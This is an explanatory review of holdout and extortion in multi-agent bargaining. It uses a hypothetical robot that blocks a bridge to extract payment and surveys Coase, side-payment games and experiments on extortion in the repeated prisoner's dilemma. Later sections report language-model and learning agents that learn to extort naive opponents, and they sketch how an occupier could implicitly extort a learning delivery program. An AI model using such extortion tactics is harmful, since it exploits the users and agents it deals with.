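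These outcomes are possible, but other equilibria of the second model have less delay or none. The user can also protect itself with a contract under which it pays nobody until every holder has agreed. There is then no sunk payment for the last holder to exploit, although any holder can still block the whole deal by refusing.

Landowners often don't know how much a developer stands to gain. Cunningham, who uses land records to study land assembly in Seattle, cites Strange (1995) in suggesting that this uncertainty makes holdout worse. Developers may buy through intermediaries to hide that they are assembling a larger site.

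### Honest refusals

A robot with no errand can't be an honest holdout, because any payment above its cost of leaving makes it better off. But another robot might be halfway through its own delivery when the user asks it to back off, and it might refuse 20 because moving would cost it 25. This refusal is honest, and if clearing the bridge is worth only 20 to the user, making the robot move would be wasteful.

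When many owners each hold a part that a buyer needs, a deal can fail even if none of them is bargaining for more. *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*, by Scott Kominers and Glen Weyl, gives the example of a buyer who needs all of 100 parts. The buyer makes each owner a single offer, generous enough to have a 95% chance of being accepted. Each owner decides by comparing the offer with what its part is worth to it. The chance that all 100 accept is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%.

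The buyer can't always solve this by offering more. Suppose each owner privately values its part at between 0 and 10, and the buyer gains 8 per part if it gets them all. The buyer can afford to offer each owner at most 8, which 80% of owners would accept. The chance of a full set is 64% with two owners and 11% with ten. With 100 owners it is practically zero, even though the parts are worth about 500 to their owners and 800 to the buyer.

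Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove that more elaborate negotiations can't avoid the problem. When everyone must agree and each agent's value is private and independent of the others', the probability of an efficient agreement goes to zero as the number of agents grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows the deal is worth making.

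Each owner has a reason to exaggerate. In a group of 100, an owner that claims its part is worth 10 instead of 5 barely changes the chance that the deal goes ahead, but may be paid more. To get honest answers, the buyer would have to pay almost every owner as if its part were worth nearly 10, for a total of almost 1,000. Kominers and Weyl therefore conclude that very large assemblies of this kind need some compulsion.

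The theorem matters less for pure occupiers if everybody knows they have no use for what they hold. Their deals fail because they ask for too much. But an occupier can pretend to be the robot with a delivery, and the user may be unable to tell.

The American Economic Association, summarising research on Los Angeles by Brooks and Lutz (2016), suggests that owners may hold out because they overestimate their leverage or for personal reasons. Either reason can stop a profitable building project.

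### Alternatives to individual parts

Having several routes improves a user's chance of getting through, but how much depends on how the routes are arranged. Suppose there are 100 bridges, each with a different holder who accepts the user's offer with probability one half. If the road crosses ten rivers and there are ten bridges over each, the user needs only one bridge per river and gets through about 99% of the time. If the same bridges form ten separate roads with ten bridges on each, the user needs all ten bridges on at least one road and gets through only about 1% of the time.

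Kominers and Weyl use this contrast to explain why holdout worries regulators more in some sales of radio spectrum than in others. A company that needs any one frequency in each region is like the user with ten bridges per river. But a company that needs a block of adjacent frequencies must buy every part of at least one block, like the user choosing between whole roads. The regulator can make this easier by moving the remaining broadcasters to other frequencies, so that any sufficiently large set of purchases can form a block. Similarly, a user that needs any 100 of 199 interchangeable servers would usually succeed if each holder were somewhat more likely than not to sell.

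Sarkar and Gupta call a seller critical if every route the buyer could profitably buy includes that seller's part. They find that a patient buyer can keep the entire gain only if no seller is critical and at least two routes tie for the cheapest, measured by what their parts are worth to the sellers. A more expensive second route therefore helps the buyer but doesn't let it keep the entire gain. Sarkar and Gupta also give an example in which the sellers keep part of the gain by forming coalitions.

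### Holdout in the laboratory

Experimenters can tell honest refusals from strategic ones because they assign the values themselves. In *Who's Holding Out?*, Winn and McCarter (2016) had students play a buyer who needed two plots and the two sellers who owned them. Each plot was worth between 50 and 100 points to its seller, and the pair was worth between 100 and 250 to the buyer. Each player knew only their own value. The buyer could make offers in up to five rounds and paid only if both sellers agreed. Everyone lost 5% of their earnings with each round of delay.

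Across 45 negotiations, 22.6% of sellers refused an offer that was higher than their own value. Buyers also offered too little. Their first offers averaged 58.6, when about 75 would have been most profitable, and even their final offers were too low 60% of the time. The buyer got both plots in 23 of the 32 negotiations where this would have created value. In four of the nine failures, neither seller had refused a profitable offer.

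The players lost 18.1% of the available value, mostly through delay. Winn and McCarter conclude that buyers held out more often than sellers, but the experiment probably undercounts the sellers who held out. A seller with a value of 70 who was determined to get 100 would look honest if the buyer never offered more than 65.

Sellers were much more stubborn in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018), an experiment in which four sellers could discuss their tactics in a text chat. Delay cost only the buyer, who also had to pay for accepted plots even if the whole purchase failed, although the experimenters would buy those plots back at a fixed price.

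In this experiment, 48.3% of sellers refused an offer above their value after tax. Sellers rejected 65.5% of the offers that were high enough to benefit a seller with any possible value for the plot, so they can't have refused these offers because the plot was worth more to them. Buyers completed only half of the 24 purchases that would have created value. The players captured 41.1% of the possible gains, and buyers received 5.5% of what was captured. This experiment differed from the two-seller experiment in several ways, so the different results can't be attributed to the larger number of sellers alone.

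Deals were more likely to go through in other experiments. In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009) found that holding out was common and on average profitable, but that nearly all the deals went through when talks could continue over several rounds. Across the earlier land-assembly experiments that DeSantis and colleagues review, an average of 9.8% of purchases failed, ranging from 0 to 59.4%.

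The evidence is less favourable to the theory that the last seller to bargain has an advantage. Swope, Wielgus and colleagues (2011), in *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem*, tested the effect of bargaining order with two sellers, known values and no cost of delay. Sellers tended to bargain more aggressively when the buyer dealt with them one after the other, but some results contradicted the theory.

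Competition reduced holdout more reliably. When Winn and McCarter let the buyer purchase a substitute plot worth 80% as much as the original pair, the share of sellers who refused profitable offers fell from 22.6% to 6.7%, and the lost value fell to 11.5%. They also describe an experiment by Cadigan and others in which the buyer needed any two of three plots. All 64 groups reached a deal, in an average of 1.85 rounds.

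## Does allowing side payments invite occupation?

If agents couldn't pay each other, the robot with no errand would stay at home. But payments also get robots out of each other's way. A robot halfway across with its own parcel might accept 8 to back off and spare the user the detour, but it has no reason to do so without a payment. Since the 1960s, economists have argued over the general question of whether letting people pay to stop a harm encourages others to cause it.

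### Coase's argument and the extortion objection

In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the people affected by a harm will reach the efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights. An outcome is efficient here if it maximizes the total of everybody's payoffs. One of his cases was *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), in which a doctor sued a neighbouring confectioner whose machinery disturbed his practice with noise and vibration.

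Suppose the noise cost the doctor 50 and the confectioner could stop it for 20. The court ruled for the doctor, so the confectioner would spend the 20. If the court had ruled for the confectioner, the doctor would have paid him between 20 and 50 to stop. The ruling determines who pays, but the noise stops either way. This result became known as the Coase theorem.

Medema (2014) argues in *The World(s) in the Model(s)* that Coase didn't think he was stating a theorem. He wanted to show that private agreements could, in theory, deal with such harms without taxes or regulation, and he was eager to move on to the real world, where bargaining is costly. He never spelled out his assumptions, and economists spent much of the 1970s arguing about what followed from them.

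Stanislaw Wellisz raised the extortion objection in 1964. If people will pay to stop a harm, somebody can threaten to start a harmful business just to collect the payment. For example, a man with no interest in making sweets could rent the house next to the doctor's and install a noisy machine. E. J. Mishan took up the problem in 1967 and George Daly and Fred Giertz in 1975, and economists were still exchanging replies about it in the *American Economic Review* in 1978. *‘A magnificent business prospect . . .’* (Medema 2014), a history of this debate, shows that each side's verdict on the Coase theorem depended on the assumptions in its model.

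If bargaining is literally costless, it does remove the waste. Instead of parking on the bridge, the robot with no errand can phone the user and offer to stay at home for a fee. Parking would earn it at most 19, so it would accept 19. The user pays, crosses an empty bridge and ends up with 71. The total is 90, the same as if the robot didn't exist, so the outcome is efficient, as the theorem implies. But the user is 19 worse off than if the robot didn't exist.

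Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, develops a version of the theorem that is valid as economic logic. But the theorem takes rights as given, so it may not cover a bridge that anyone may seize, where the right to be there belongs to whoever arrives first. The robot acquires something to sell by parking, so the prospect of payment affects who initially holds the right.

### Entry and competition

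In a related dispute, David Bramhall and Edwin Mills argued in 1966 that paying polluters to cut back has the same effect on pollution as charging them for it only in the short run. They were replying to economists who had treated the two as equivalent. In the long run, payments attract new firms to the industry because they leave polluters with higher profits than they would have had without intervention, while charges lower profits and cause firms to leave.

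The legal scholar Guido Calabresi raised the same doubt in a footnote in 1965 but withdrew it in 1968. He now argued that bargaining would remove inefficiency in the long run as well as the short run, because victims would pay new polluters to stay out if their entry would do more harm than good.

This works if the number of possible entrants is small and known. On the bridge, a user that has paid one robot 19 to stay at home can face the same demand from the next robot, which also stands to make 19. Paying both would cost 38, and an open bridge is worth only 30 to the user. A user that expects more robots to phone shouldn't pay the first one. Calabresi's reply would require every robot that might ever come to join a single agreement, including robots not yet built.

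Warren Nutter, a former colleague of Coase's, defended the theorem differently in 1968. He imagined a farm and a cattle ranch on neighbouring plots, where the cattle trample the crops. A single owner of both plots would keep cattle only if they were worth more than the damage. Nutter argued that separate owners would reach the same result, and that the law would affect only how much each plot earned.

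His defence depends on the land having owners. Anyone who wants to set up a noisy machine next to the doctor needs the house next door, and a landlord who knows what the threat is worth can charge for it. The doctor can also rent the house himself. But a robot can occupy an unowned bridge without paying rent, so it gives up only the 5 it takes to get there.

Herbert Mohring and Hayden Boyd added in 1971 that the holder of a legal right of this kind has to carry on a particular activity to be rewarded for it, so the right isn't a fixed gift. Similarly, a robot has to occupy the bridge, or seem likely to, before anybody will pay it to leave. If a city gave every existing robot 20 whether or not it parked, the money would not attract any robots to the bridge.

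Defenders of the theorem also appealed to competition among would-be extorters. This reply is right when the user has several equivalent options and a different occupier holds each. Suppose two bridges are interchangeable and a different robot blocks each one. The user needs only one bridge, so the robots undercut each other until the price is close to zero, and both lose the 11 they have spent. A robot that expects a rival to block one of the bridges should not block the other.

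With only one bridge, a rival can't undercut the robot that is already there. It can race to get there first, which adds to the waste, or wait nearby and take the empty place before the user crosses. If a rival takes the place half the time, paying the first occupier frees the bridge only half the time, and the most the user would pay falls from 30 to 15. Once the chance of a replacement is above 63%, the user would pay less than the occupier's minimum of 11, and occupation is no longer profitable. But this competition doesn't help the user, because the risk of a replacement makes the bridge worth less to the user as well as to the occupier.

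### When promises make things worse

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) models how people make their offers, which Coase didn't specify, as a two-stage game. First, all the players simultaneously announce what they will pay each other for each possible combination of moves. Then they make their moves. Promises are binding and cost nothing to write, and everybody knows everybody's payoffs. Turrini's robot Ann used this kind of promise to get help with her block. Even under these ideal conditions, the players may fail to reach the efficient outcome.

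*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates the problem with a game that could describe two robots approaching a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each can give way or drive on. In the last column, robot 1 has promised robot 2 a payment of 20 if robot 1 gives way and robot 2 drives on. Each pair lists robot 1's payoff first.

| Moves | Without promises | With robot 1's promise |
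|---|---|---|
| Both give way | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Robot 1 gives way, robot 2 drives on | 1, 2 | −19, 22 |
| Robot 1 drives on, robot 2 gives way | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both drive on | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

Without promises, one equilibrium is for robot 1 to give way and robot 2 to drive on, which gives the highest total, 3. The promise, though it looks generous, is meant to make giving way so bad for robot 1 that it does better by driving on whatever robot 2 does. Robot 2 therefore gives way. Robot 1 gets 2 instead of 1, the total falls from 3 to 2, and robot 1 never has to pay the 20.

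Robot 2 could use the same trick to secure at least 2 for itself. Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the amount it could secure if it were the only player able to make promises. They prove that with two players, an outcome can survive the promise stage only if it gives each player at least its solo payoff. The best outcome here can't survive, because it is worth only 3 in total and the solo payoffs add up to at least 4.

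Promises to match each other's contributions can fail for the same reason. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, two players can each pay 5 to provide a unit of something both enjoy. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gains 2, but neither wants to contribute on its own. They could solve this if each promised to pay the other 2 for contributing. But if the first player makes this promise, the second does better by promising to pay the first slightly more than 1 for every unit that either provides. The first player then contributes alone, and the second gets nearly 3 instead of 2.

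The failure comes from each player's moves affecting the other. If only one player harms the other, as when a steel mill pollutes a laundry's air, Jackson and Wilkie find that the efficient outcome can be an equilibrium, as Coase argued. The laundry promises the mill exactly what the mill would lose by cutting back. An occupied bridge is close to this case. If the parked robot gains 1 per period from a radio signal and would stay for three periods, the user can promise it 3 to leave.

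But an occupier can also make promises, and could use one instead of a deposit to make its threat believable. Suppose it promises the user 100 if it leaves the bridge after the user has refused to pay. This doesn't work with only two agents, because the user can promise to give back 95 of the 100. The occupier then loses 10 by leaving and 11 by staying, so it leaves, and the user keeps the other 5.

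Such a promise is much harder to undo when the occupier also makes it to a bystander. If the occupier promises the user and a third robot 100 each should it leave, leaving costs it 200. The user would have to offer it at least 194 to leave and would get only 100 back, a net cost of 94, which is more than the bridge is worth to the user. Jackson and Wilkie show that with three or more players, this kind of commitment makes efficient outcomes easier to reach, because players can bind themselves to cooperate. But an occupier can also use such a commitment to bind itself to stay. The user and the third robot could still cancel the promise if they acted together.

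Geffner and colleagues propose a remedy for the problem in the two-robot game. Players make promises over many rounds, and any player can end the process after any round. A cap on how much each player can promise per round stops anyone from transforming the game in a single round. Suppose two players would get 10 and −3 from a joint project and 0 each without it. The first player promises the second 1 per round for six rounds, which changes the project's payoffs to 4 and 3. If either tries anything else, the other ends the process and they don't do the project.

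The paper proves that, apart from some unusual cases, this procedure can achieve any division of the largest possible total that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. The effect on occupation depends on that equilibrium. If the robot with no errand would have stayed at home, the total is already at its maximum of 90, so no payment can benefit both sides. If the robot would have been on the bridge anyway, the procedure can free the bridge, but only by giving the robot more than it would get by staying.

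### Payments between agents that learn

So far, the agents have known each other's payoffs and worked out their best moves, but software agents often learn by trial and error. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies owners who each send a learning agent to play the same game many times. At the start, each owner decides how much its agent will pay the others after each round, depending on what every agent did in that round. The agents are "no-regret" learners: in the long run, each does about as well on average as it would have done by playing the best single move in every round.

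In Kolumbus and colleagues' first example, two agents learn to defect against each other and earn 1/3 each per round. If one owner has its agent pay the other agent slightly more than 1/3 whenever that agent cooperates, it learns to cooperate. The paying agent then earns almost 5/3 per round and the other slightly more than 1/3. Kolumbus and colleagues show that in a wide range of games at least one owner gains by introducing payments, so a world in which learning agents don't pay each other is unstable.

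They also prove that when there are only two players, no equilibrium with payments leaves either of them worse off than if neither could pay, because a player that was losing out could cancel the other's payments by handing them back. Suppose a user faces a single robot with no errand. Without payments, the robot would learn to stay away and the user would get 90. The user must therefore get at least 90 in any equilibrium with payments, and since 90 is the total available, the robot gets nothing.

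The protection disappears if the robot gains even a little from being on the bridge. It would then block the bridge even without payments, and the theorem guarantees the user only the 60 it gets from the detour. The result also assumes that owners base their payments only on the latest round. In repeated play, a more calculating opponent may be able to extort an agent that only learns which action has the highest payoff.

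With more than two players, payments between some of them can harm another who cannot cancel them. In auctions, payments between bidders can similarly harm the seller. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, and one bidder values the item at 100 and another at 50. Without payments, learning agents end up with a price of about 50, so the first bidder gains about 50 and the second gains nothing. Kolumbus and colleagues calculate that the first bidder should pay the second 25 whenever the second bids zero. On average, the first then gains 56.25 and the second 25, while the seller's revenue falls by more than half.

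The second bidder gets this money for not competing, which resembles being paid to leave a bridge. But the best payment is half the item's value to that bidder. A bidder with no use for the item would receive nothing, because a no-regret learner wouldn't keep bidding for it.

In *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) ask whether Coase's result holds when nobody knows the payoffs at the start. In their model, an upstream firm's choices affect a downstream firm, for example through pollution. Both learn from the results of their own choices. If the firms can't pay each other, the upstream firm learns to do what is best for itself, and the combined loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

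The paper then gives the upstream firm the right to choose and lets the downstream firm pay it to choose differently. The downstream firm first has to learn how much to offer. For each possible choice, it makes the same offer for a batch of rounds and counts how often the upstream firm accepts. It lowers the next offer if the upstream firm usually accepts and raises it if the upstream firm usually refuses. Once the downstream firm has estimated the smallest payment the upstream firm will accept for each choice, it adds a small margin and learns which choice is worth buying.

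Scheid and colleagues prove that the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. They also simulated two firms with ten possible output levels over five million rounds. The upstream firm did best on its own at level 5, while the two firms together did best at level 8. With payments, the firms converged on level 8.

Scheid and colleagues recover Coase's result for two agents, assuming that rights are fixed from the start and that the upstream firm responds to each offer in good faith. Suppose an occupier, in the role of the upstream firm, gains 1 a day from a server that would save its user 30 a day. The user's algorithm might offer 15, then 7.5 once the occupier accepts, and continue down towards 1. But an occupier that understood the algorithm could refuse every offer below 25. The algorithm would then offer 22.5, be refused again, and settle near 25. The occupier would lose money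 while it was refusing but could make up for it later. Scheid and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the upstream firm does nearly as well as possible within each batch of offers.

### Can payments always buy off a harmful agent?

Some researchers on multi-agent systems have treated payments as a general remedy for harmful behaviour. *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička, defines an action as adversarial if, compared with an alternative available to the agent, it greatly reduces the total payoff and brings the agent a loss or only a small profit. The action is "rationally adversarial" if it also gives the agent its highest payoff.

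One argument is that if agents can negotiate and transfer payoffs, the others can always pay a rationally adversarial agent enough to make it cooperate. This reasoning comes from James Fearon's work on war. Fighting destroys value, so there should be some agreement that both sides prefer to fighting.

This is correct for a harm that is already under way. Any payment between 3 and 30 would make both the user and the robot with the radio signal better off, although private information can still prevent them from agreeing on one.

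Before the harm begins, expecting the same payment gives the agent a reason to start it. The robot with no errand seizes the bridge only because it expects a transfer, and the seizure lowers the total by 11. At a price of 20, the robot's profit would be 9. The user could offer it 9 to stay at home, but that would give every idle robot a reason to say it was planning to come.

Rehák and colleagues do not model whether side payments invite occupation, because their formal model has a single round and takes the agents' available actions as given. They do say that an agent's payoff should include the profits it expects from later encounters, and they accept that agents may harm others for a long-term advantage. They also cite Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, who assume an aggressor may start a war for the profit it can get by threatening one. If their model included what an agent expects to be paid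 for stopping, it would also have to count the harms agents cause in order to be paid.

Whether a system gains from allowing payments then depends on how often each kind of robot turns up. Suppose that on 10 of every 100 trips, the user meets a robot with its own parcel that would back off for 8. Each deal saves the user 30, for a net gain of 22, so allowing payments adds 220 in total. If payments also attract occupiers and users always pay them, each occupation wastes 11, and the system still gains if there are fewer than 20 occupations. But if users refuse half the time and the occupiers stay, the average waste rises to 26, and nine occupations are enough to wipe out the gain.

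## What happens when the agents meet again and learn?

An occupier that makes one demand and never returns has no reason to stay on the bridge after a refusal. Now suppose the user crosses every morning and the occupier can come every morning too. Staying after a refusal still costs the occupier 6, but doing so may secure payments on later mornings.

The discount factor δ now applies to a delay of one day. It can also stand for the chance that the agents meet again. If neither minds waiting, but each meeting has a 10% chance of being their last, δ is 0.9.

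### Losses that pay off later

Suppose the occupier demands 20 each morning. The user pays as long as the occupier has never backed down, and stops paying for good once it has. Each payment leaves the occupier with 15, after the 5 it spends on reaching the bridge. If the user refuses one morning, the occupier can leave and lose this income, or spend 6 on staying and keep it. It stays if

hT ≤ δ(p − s) / (1 − δ)

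The right-hand side is the present value of all later payments. In the running example, the condition holds if δ is at least 6/21, or about 0.29, so even a fairly impatient occupier would stay. The user then does best to pay, because refusing costs 30 instead of 20 and the occupier will be back tomorrow whether or not it is paid.

But a refusal can also be an investment. Suppose the occupier would give up for good after n refusals in a row. On each of those mornings the user takes the detour and loses 10 more than it would by paying, and from then on it saves 20 a morning. Refusing is worthwhile if

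δⁿ ≥ (v − p) / v

With δ at 0.9, the user could refuse ten times without losing overall. The occupier can make a similar calculation. It loses 11 each morning it stays on the bridge unpaid, and if the user gave in after n such mornings, the occupier would gain 15 a morning from then on. The table shows how many mornings each could hold out without losing overall if it was sure the other would eventually give in.

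| Demand | User | Occupier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 25 | 17 | 9 |

A greedy demand strengthens the user's resolve more than the occupier's, so the occupier has a reason to ask for less. The numbers are only upper limits because neither agent knows when the other will give in.

Repetition therefore allows two equilibria. In one, the user pays every morning because the occupier would otherwise stay. In the other, the user always refuses and the occupier never comes. If both know which meeting will be their last, only the second is subgame perfect, because the threat to stay is empty at the last meeting and therefore at every earlier one. The same reasoning applies when the occupier can inflict harm only a fixed number of times.

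A user that expects more demands may also limit what it could lose. Choi and Thum (2004), in *The Economics of Repeated Extortion*, study corrupt officials who can ask for more once an entrepreneur has made an investment that can't be recovered. Entrepreneurs respond with a "fly-by-night" strategy, choosing technology with an inefficiently low sunk cost. Similarly, a user may decide against building a money-saving depot at the foot of the bridge, because the depot would make the detour longer and raise the price of every later crossing.

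### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most research on repeated extortion uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting is always better in a single round, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

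Game theorists generally assumed that neither player could force an unfair split when the game repeats. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one can. Their extorter looks only at the last round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. If sX is the extorter's average payoff and sY the victim's, these probabilities enforce the relation

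sX − 1 = χ(sY − 1)

The extortion factor χ (the Greek letter chi) is how many times more than the victim the extorter gains over mutual defection. Here is their strategy for χ = 3:

| Last round | Payoffs (extorter, victim) | Balance | Extorter's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0, 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
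| Only the victim cooperated | 5, 0 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The "balance" is (extorter's payoff − 1) − 3 × (victim's payoff − 1). The extorter sets its probability of cooperating in the next round by starting from 1 if it has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected, and adding 1/26 of the balance. Its rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so these adjustments must average zero in the long run. The balance must therefore also average zero, which is the relation above. This holds whatever the victim does and however much of the past it remembers.

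The victim still controls the total payoff. If it always defects, both players average 1. If it cooperates at random half the time, the extorter averages 2.56 and the victim 1.52. If it always cooperates, the extorter gets 3.73 and the victim 1.91, the most either can get under this strategy. A victim that cares only about its own payoff will therefore cooperate fully. A higher χ would raise the extorter's payoff to as much as 4.33, but the victim's best payoff would fall towards 1, leaving it almost no reason to cooperate.

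Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of victim. One adjusts its play to raise its own score without thinking about the extorter, and gradually comes to cooperate fully. The other realises that the extorter might change its strategy, so it faces something like an ultimatum game. It can defect, which lowers both scores, in the hope that the extorter will settle for less. This can't work if the extorter has fixed its strategy and won't revise it.

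The prisoner's dilemma differs from an occupation game because both players have something to contribute, and even the victim of a χ = 3 strategy does better than under mutual defection. The robot with no errand contributes nothing, and the user would be better off if it had never come. Punishment also hurts the punisher less in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who defects gains by it in that round, whereas the occupier loses 2 for every period it blocks the bridge. The exact payoff relation is specific to a particular strategy in a particular game, so it doesn't predict what the user would pay the robot to leave the bridge.

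On the bridge too, a victim that considers only its own payoff gives in to an occupier that follows a fixed rule. The occupier must still leave the victim some gain from giving in, and the victim can resist only by accepting a loss.

Whether people give in may also depend on the game. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, had people play repeated social dilemmas against each other. Players tried to extort, but they succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse. The repeated bridge game has an equilibrium in which the occupier gets paid, if the occupier is patient enough.

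### How people respond to an extorter

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyzes the data, lists the payoffs in euros at a tenth of the usual numbers, so mutual cooperation earned each player €0.30.

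Two of the programs were extortionate, and the stronger one enforced an extortion factor of 3. The other two were generous, meaning they rewarded cooperation at a similar rate but never earned more than their opponent. In theory, students facing any of the four programs would earn the most by always cooperating.

| Program | Students | Program's average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | €0.192 |
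| Mildly extortionate | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | 16 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than their opponents but less than the generous programs. The strongest extorter would have made about €0.37 per round from a student who always cooperated, nearly twice what it got. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortion, compared with 67.7% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated.

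By refusing to cooperate 10 percentage points more often against the strong extorter, a student lost about €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029, 2.6 times as much. More than half of the participants later said a concern for equality had affected their decisions. An occupier that expects people to pay whenever paying costs them less than refusing may therefore collect less than it expects.

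This resistance depends on the circumstances. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played for longer and knew that their opponent was a computer. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and extortion earned more. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. People may see less point in punishing a program than a person, which might benefit a robot on a bridge.

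Power over the victim also helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partners. The 13 who used extortion earned 27.1 cents on average, the 16 who didn't earned 22.1, and the extortioners' partners earned 16.1.

An extorter that meets many opponents also needs to consider its total income. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament with 204 strategies. A fixed extortion strategy with χ = 3 won 86% of its matches but came 202nd by score, averaging 1.81 per turn, because it spent most of its time in mutual defection. The top-scoring strategy averaged 2.94 but won 23% of its matches. The best strategies extorted weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones. A successful occupier might likewise need to identify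 which users will pay and leave the others alone.

### Agents that learn to extort

A programmer or mathematician built extortion into these strategies. Software agents can also discover it by learning that their behaviour affects what others learn.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A naive learner updates its strategy after each batch of games and treats its opponent as part of the environment. A learning-aware agent observes its opponent over many batches and updates only after the last one, so it can take into account how its own moves change the opponent's later play.

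Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they started out always defecting. In one version of the experiment, they first got the naive learner to cooperate and then exploited it towards the end. But when two agents that had learned to extort naive learners met each other, they moved towards cooperation. An extortionate strategy rewards its opponent for cooperating more, so each agent pushed the other to cooperate more.

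Agents learned to cooperate in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents, but a group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Without naive learners, they couldn't observe anyone else learning, so they couldn't discover that their own behaviour could change an opponent's.

Meulemans and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a game where two players pick apples that grow faster if somebody cleans a river. Players can also "zap" each other, which freezes the target for a while. Learning-aware agents got naive ones to do more of the cleaning. The naive agents still earned more than they did against opponents trained by other methods, because there was less zapping and more fruit.

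Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents don't have to be built as naive or learning-aware. They trained sequence models, the family that includes language models, half the time against each other and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The models weren't told whom they were facing, so they learned to work it out and adapt within a single game of 100 rounds.

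This adaptability made the models vulnerable to extortion. When the researchers froze one and trained a new model against it, the new model learned to extort it. When two extorters were trained against each other, they again moved towards cooperation. If the researchers told the models who their opponent was, or left out the fixed strategies, the models ended up defecting.

The move from mutual extortion to cooperation helps agents that can hurt each other equally. It helps the user at the bridge less, because the user can withhold only the payment. The result would be more relevant if each robot regularly needed bridges that the other could block.

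Language models can also learn to exploit a learning opponent. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters. One copy, the opponent, updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, saw a running summary of all the moves so far and updated only after five episodes. The table shows their average payoffs per round after training, along with those of two ordinary learners.

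| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent's payoff ended up far below the 1 it could have secured by always defecting. A perfectly rational victim would never accept this, but the shaper reduced its own cooperation gradually enough that the opponent kept cooperating. So a learner may give up more than its payment ceiling.

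Chicken is closer to the bridge example. Each player can swerve or go straight, and going straight is the better move if the other swerves but disastrous if neither does. When two ordinary learners played, one ended up always swerving, and either was equally likely to be the one that did. The shaper often went straight from early in training, and its opponent learned to swerve. The models could only choose between two moves and couldn't negotiate, so the experiment doesn't show how a larger model would handle a demand made in words.

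Language models can adapt without further training. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered them in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models tended to cooperate first, retaliate when provoked and forgive, and they detected within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy. This should help them against a crude extorter, but Weis and colleagues' results suggest that a patient opponent can exploit fast adaptation.

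The training method also matters. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to increase their own reward, consistently made language models greedy in social dilemmas. Models trained with Advantage Alignment instead learned to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors, and they resisted exploitation even by agents trained to exploit them.

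### Extortion without a demand

An occupier can extort an agent that learns without demanding anything. In implicit extortion, the extorter harms the victim whenever it doesn't do what the extorter wants, and lets it learn from the results.

Suppose a delivery program can tick an optional box that sends 20 to the occupier's account. Whenever the program leaves the box empty, a robot parks on the bridge. Trips cost 30 in total with the box ticked and 40 without. A program that learns from its average costs will start ticking the box, even if it has no information that another agent is involved.

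Once the program has learned this, the occupier rarely needs to blockade. Learning programs usually try something different now and then, in case it works better. If this one leaves the box empty on one trip in ten, the occupier collects 9 × 20 = 180 over ten trips and spends 11 on a single blockade. The occupier would profit as long as the program left the box empty on fewer than 65% of trips.

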